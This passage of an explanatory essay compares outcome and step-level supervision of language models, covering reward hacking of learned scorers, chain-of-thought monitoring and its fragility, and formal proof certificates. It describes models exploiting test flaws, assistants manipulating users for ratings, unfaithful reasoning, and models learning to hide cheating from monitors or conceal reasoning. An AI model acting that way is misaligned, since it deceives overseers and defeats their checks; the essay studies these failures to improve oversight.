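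The team counted wrong final answers, then asked human raters to look for mistakes in solutions with correct final answers. Some versions also used a checker, a second model that scored solutions and helped pick the best of 96 attempts.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |
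| Final answers only, plus a checker trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps, plus a checker trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only, with a checker also guiding the training | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two versions look almost the same to anyone who sees only the answers. For example, one task was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and gave the right answer, 12.

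Outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens (short pieces of text) per question, though, while the written solutions took hundreds. The last row also shows that final answers alone can produce mostly sound reasoning if developers use them to train a checker. That checker agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. An assistant trained on user ratings, by contrast, could raise its score by manipulating the user.

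The error rates for steps are also uncertain because the raters disagreed. For the model trained on final answers alone, the rate was 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger experiment on harder problems from the MATH dataset. They collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues used. This time process supervision clearly produced better final answers too, and the best system solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. The two experiments used different models, problems and amounts of feedback, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

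### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

These results made step-level feedback look promising, but one of the best-known reasoning models was trained without it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes rewarding an early version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked place, regardless of the reasoning's content. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

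For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 attempts. The training method gave attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r)/(standard deviation of r)

where rᵢ is its reward. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. A solution with "2 days in a day" in the middle would get the same +1.7 as a flawless one.

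DeepSeek tried process reward models (networks trained to score individual steps) and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Third, a model trained against a learned scorer will exploit the scorer's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the scorer takes more computation.

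The last objection is to learned scorers more than to steps. DeepSeek also avoided learned scorers for the final answers to maths and coding problems, using fixed rules instead, such as comparing a number with the known answer or running a program on test cases. It did use a learned scorer for general helpfulness, where no such rule exists, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also found that step scores worked well for ranking finished solutions. DeepSeek's experience is therefore better evidence against training on checks that a model can fool than against looking at steps.

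R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate, a small example of the trade-off Stuhlmüller and Byun had expected.

### What later work found about checking steps

Researchers have since confirmed several of DeepSeek's concerns. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that step scores help identify which parts of a long solution deserve credit, but that models trained directly on them can exploit the scorer's quirks. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step scorers typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and they also do worse than general language models asked to criticise each step.

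*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) explains that a checker can accept a wrong step, reject a right one, or notice an error but blame the wrong step. Small error rates add up over a long solution. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps will reject about 39% of flawless 50-step solutions, since 0.99^50 is about 0.61.

Some developers avoid human labels by estimating a step's value from what happens next. They might restart the model from that step eight times and score it 0.75 if six of the attempts reach the right answer. Because the score comes from outcomes, a false step such as "There are 2 days in a day" can score high if the model usually recovers from it.

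*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single action by an AI agent, such as editing a file or sending a message, often has no clear right or wrong, so developers estimate its value from eventual results. The paper proposes writing each step as part of a program with a declared type of input and output, then checking these automatically. A step that should return a date but returns a name fails. Unlike a learned scorer, this check involves no guesswork, but a check of the type alone would accept the wrong date.

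According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most work on step scoring has stayed with formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* studies systems that look up documents while they reason, so a checker has to confirm both that a step follows and that the documents support it. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a biology laboratory protocol and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol, which is sensible because ordinary steps can be wrong in combination. For example, adding an enzyme and heating a tube to 95 °C are both routine, but doing them in that order would destroy most enzymes.

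Missing steps cause a similar problem. In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024), a checker gave very low scores to an invented ibuprofen treatment and an invented neurologist referral. The note also left out a planned MRI scan. No sentence in the note was wrong about the scan, so the checker needed a separate completeness score to catch the omission.

People who supervise AI by its steps also have to decide how hard a step may be to check. Under the labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond maths, a step counts as good only if common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference can confirm it. A correct step that takes great effort to verify counts as bad. A model trained on these labels should be easier to follow, but it may also learn to avoid correct arguments that few people could check.

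### Written reasoning as an intermediate quantity

Supervisors can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, without using it for training. An automated monitor can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such monitoring is a valuable but fragile opportunity.

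The argument depends on how transformers compute, since nearly all leading language models are transformers. They pass information up through a fixed number of layers for each token they produce. Information can get from a late layer back to an earlier one only by becoming text that the model then reads. For a long enough series of dependent steps, the model therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory, much as a person needs paper to multiply two large numbers.

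On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning because it tends to, even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less reliable than need, since training could remove it. Even so, models that exploited flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and monitors that read this reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only the actions.

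A chain of thought looks like the intermediate quantity in a staged pipeline, but it meets the conditions for a useful check only partly.

The words in a chain of thought have public meanings, which is an advantage over the 512 numbers at a point in GraphCast. But training on outcomes doesn't require the model to keep using words with those meanings. R1-Zero drifted mildly from ordinary usage when it mixed languages. Korbak and colleagues note that a model could in principle use words to carry information that people can't decode, much as a concept score can carry information beyond its label. They think this is unlikely by default, because models first learn to write from human text.

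When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, its answer depends on that text. Even then, other relevant reasoning may never appear in it. Korbak and colleagues cite several studies, three of them from 2025, as evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answers. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question, but switches to C when someone adds a note saying a professor prefers C. If its reasoning gives only chemical arguments for C, the reasoning is unfaithful, because the note changed the answer. Researchers can also edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, as with driving models that write out their reasons.

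The hardest condition to meet is having something independent to compare the text with. Claims such as "6 × 2 = 12" and "the file contains 40 rows" are easy to check. But if an agent writes "I deleted the file because it was a duplicate", a supervisor can confirm from the computer only that the file was a duplicate, because the computer has no record of the agent's reason.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts monitoring failures differently. The reasoning may leave out information needed to predict the model's behaviour, it may present that information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. Missing information is the most serious failure because a better monitor cannot supply it. The paper also reports that developers can train models to be easier to monitor, and that this made their reasoning more faithful. These gains are encouraging,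 but they might not survive further training or deliberate evasion. Recent models can also do more without writing anything down.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) treats this as a matter of accountability and argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

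### Where the comparison with science holds

Several habits from scientific pipelines also work for language models: keeping complete records, replacing one step and rerunning the rest, and looking for a measurement that the model didn't produce. If an agent writes that all 40 software tests passed, investigators can check that claim against the test program's own log. That log serves the same purpose as the A-Lab's X-ray patterns, which let outside chemists dispute the laboratory's conclusions.

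An experiment can sometimes test an agent's stated reason. Suppose an agent skips a set of tests and writes that they were too slow. An investigator can make the tests fast and run the agent again. If it still skips them, slowness was probably not the reason. But someone has to design a new experiment for each reason, whereas a weather centre can use the same procedure every day to compare every temperature in its analysis with thermometer readings.

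Breaking work into steps can also give people too much confidence. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) studied people who checked an AI's data analysis by reading its code and inspecting the intermediate variables. A step-by-step design made them more confident in their checking. One participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step. Relying on that inspection could be a mistake if each step was correct but the analysis answered the wrong question.

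The biggest difference from science is that a model can adapt to the checks people apply to it. A weather station doesn't change the air temperature by reporting it, but training changes a language model. If developers penalise a visible sign of misbehaviour during training, the model may stop showing the sign but still misbehave.

Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 100 programming tasks, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in eight of them. Its developers then train it with a penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating, and afterwards the monitor finds only one case per 100 tasks. The model may now cheat on about one task and still mention it, or it may still cheat on 10 and mention only one. The monitor's count is the same either way, so the developers need evidence that played no part in the training, such as hidden test cases that expose a program written only to pass the visible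 ones.

Keeping one check, such as the energy budget, out of training also helps with weather and climate models that have to obey physical laws. Unlike these models, a capable language model may infer from its instructions or surroundings that a monitor is reading its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that future models may hide their reasoning deliberately.

This creates a conflict between training a model on its steps and using them to monitor it. Ought wanted people to train systems on good steps. Korbak and colleagues value written reasoning partly because developers haven't trained on it directly, so the model has been under less pressure to make it look acceptable. They don't rule out scoring the steps, which might make them weaker evidence, and say a large improvement in a model's behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. Even training on final answers can affect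 the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

### Checking a proof instead of the process

For some tasks, people can check an AI's answer without knowing how the AI reached it. They can ask for a certificate, which is information that lets anyone confirm the answer by a fixed procedure. If an AI says that 8,051 is not prime, it can supply the factors 83 and 97. Multiplying them confirms the answer, whether the AI found them by reasoning or by luck.

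A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical theorem. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a small example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The first line assumes A, the second assumes B, the third repeats A, citing the first, and the fourth concludes that B implies A. A computer can check that each line follows from the ones it cites by a permitted rule. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the lines or why.

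On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

Computers checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after confirming that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. None of these criteria concerns how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all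 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

People still had to judge the statement, because a valid proof could have established a different theorem if someone had defined a term wrongly. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, and experts had examined the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The communities put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved. A few people could therefore audit a short definition and leave the 17 million lines to the checkers.

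Each line of such a proof meets the conditions that written reasoning often fails. Its meaning is fixed, the rules of logic are independent of the author, and the checker accepts the conclusion only if the lines it depends on are valid. However, the proof doesn't record the search that produced it, and Claude may have tried thousands of ideas that don't appear there. A certificate also wouldn't show whether an AI had misused someone's computer account during the search, so its supervisors would still need to monitor its actions.

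### Which tasks can have certificates

*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, fully in Lean. Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes how a language model can check these. The checker splits a proof into minimal steps and treats each as unverified until everything it uses has a proof or a precise source. It may call a step flawed only if it can point to an explicit error, and it may not repair a step by substituting a different argument. These rules make the checker less likely to accept a plausible gap, but a model still makes the final judgement and can be wrong.

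Software can have certificates too. The Lean project's website describes how Amazon Web Services verifies Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. The proof doesn't cover the production code, so they test whether the code matches the model by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

A proof about software shows only that the program meets its specification. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list, but its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

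| Task | Possible certificate | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Formal proof | Whether the formal statement means what they intended |
| Write a program to a specification | Proof that it meets the specification | Whether the specification is complete and describes the running system |
| Find a timetable without clashes | The timetable | Whether a better one exists |
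| Reconstruct an MRI image | Agreement with the readings, which is only partial | Details that the scanner didn't measure |
| Forecast the weather | None in advance | Whether the forecast comes true |
| Recommend a long-term policy | None | Whether the facts, predictions and priorities are sound |

A certificate is possible when the question is precisely defined and someone can check the answer without new observations. A forecast can't have one, because no calculation can guarantee tomorrow's rain, but forecasters find out quickly whether they were right. A recommendation about vaccination over the next 30 years has neither a certificate nor an early result. Ought's case for judging steps is most persuasive here, because supervisors have little else to judge. They could check whether the AI had quoted a clinical trial correctly and done the arithmetic correctly. It would be much harder to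 tell whether it had given the trial the right weight, and two competent experts might disagree about that.
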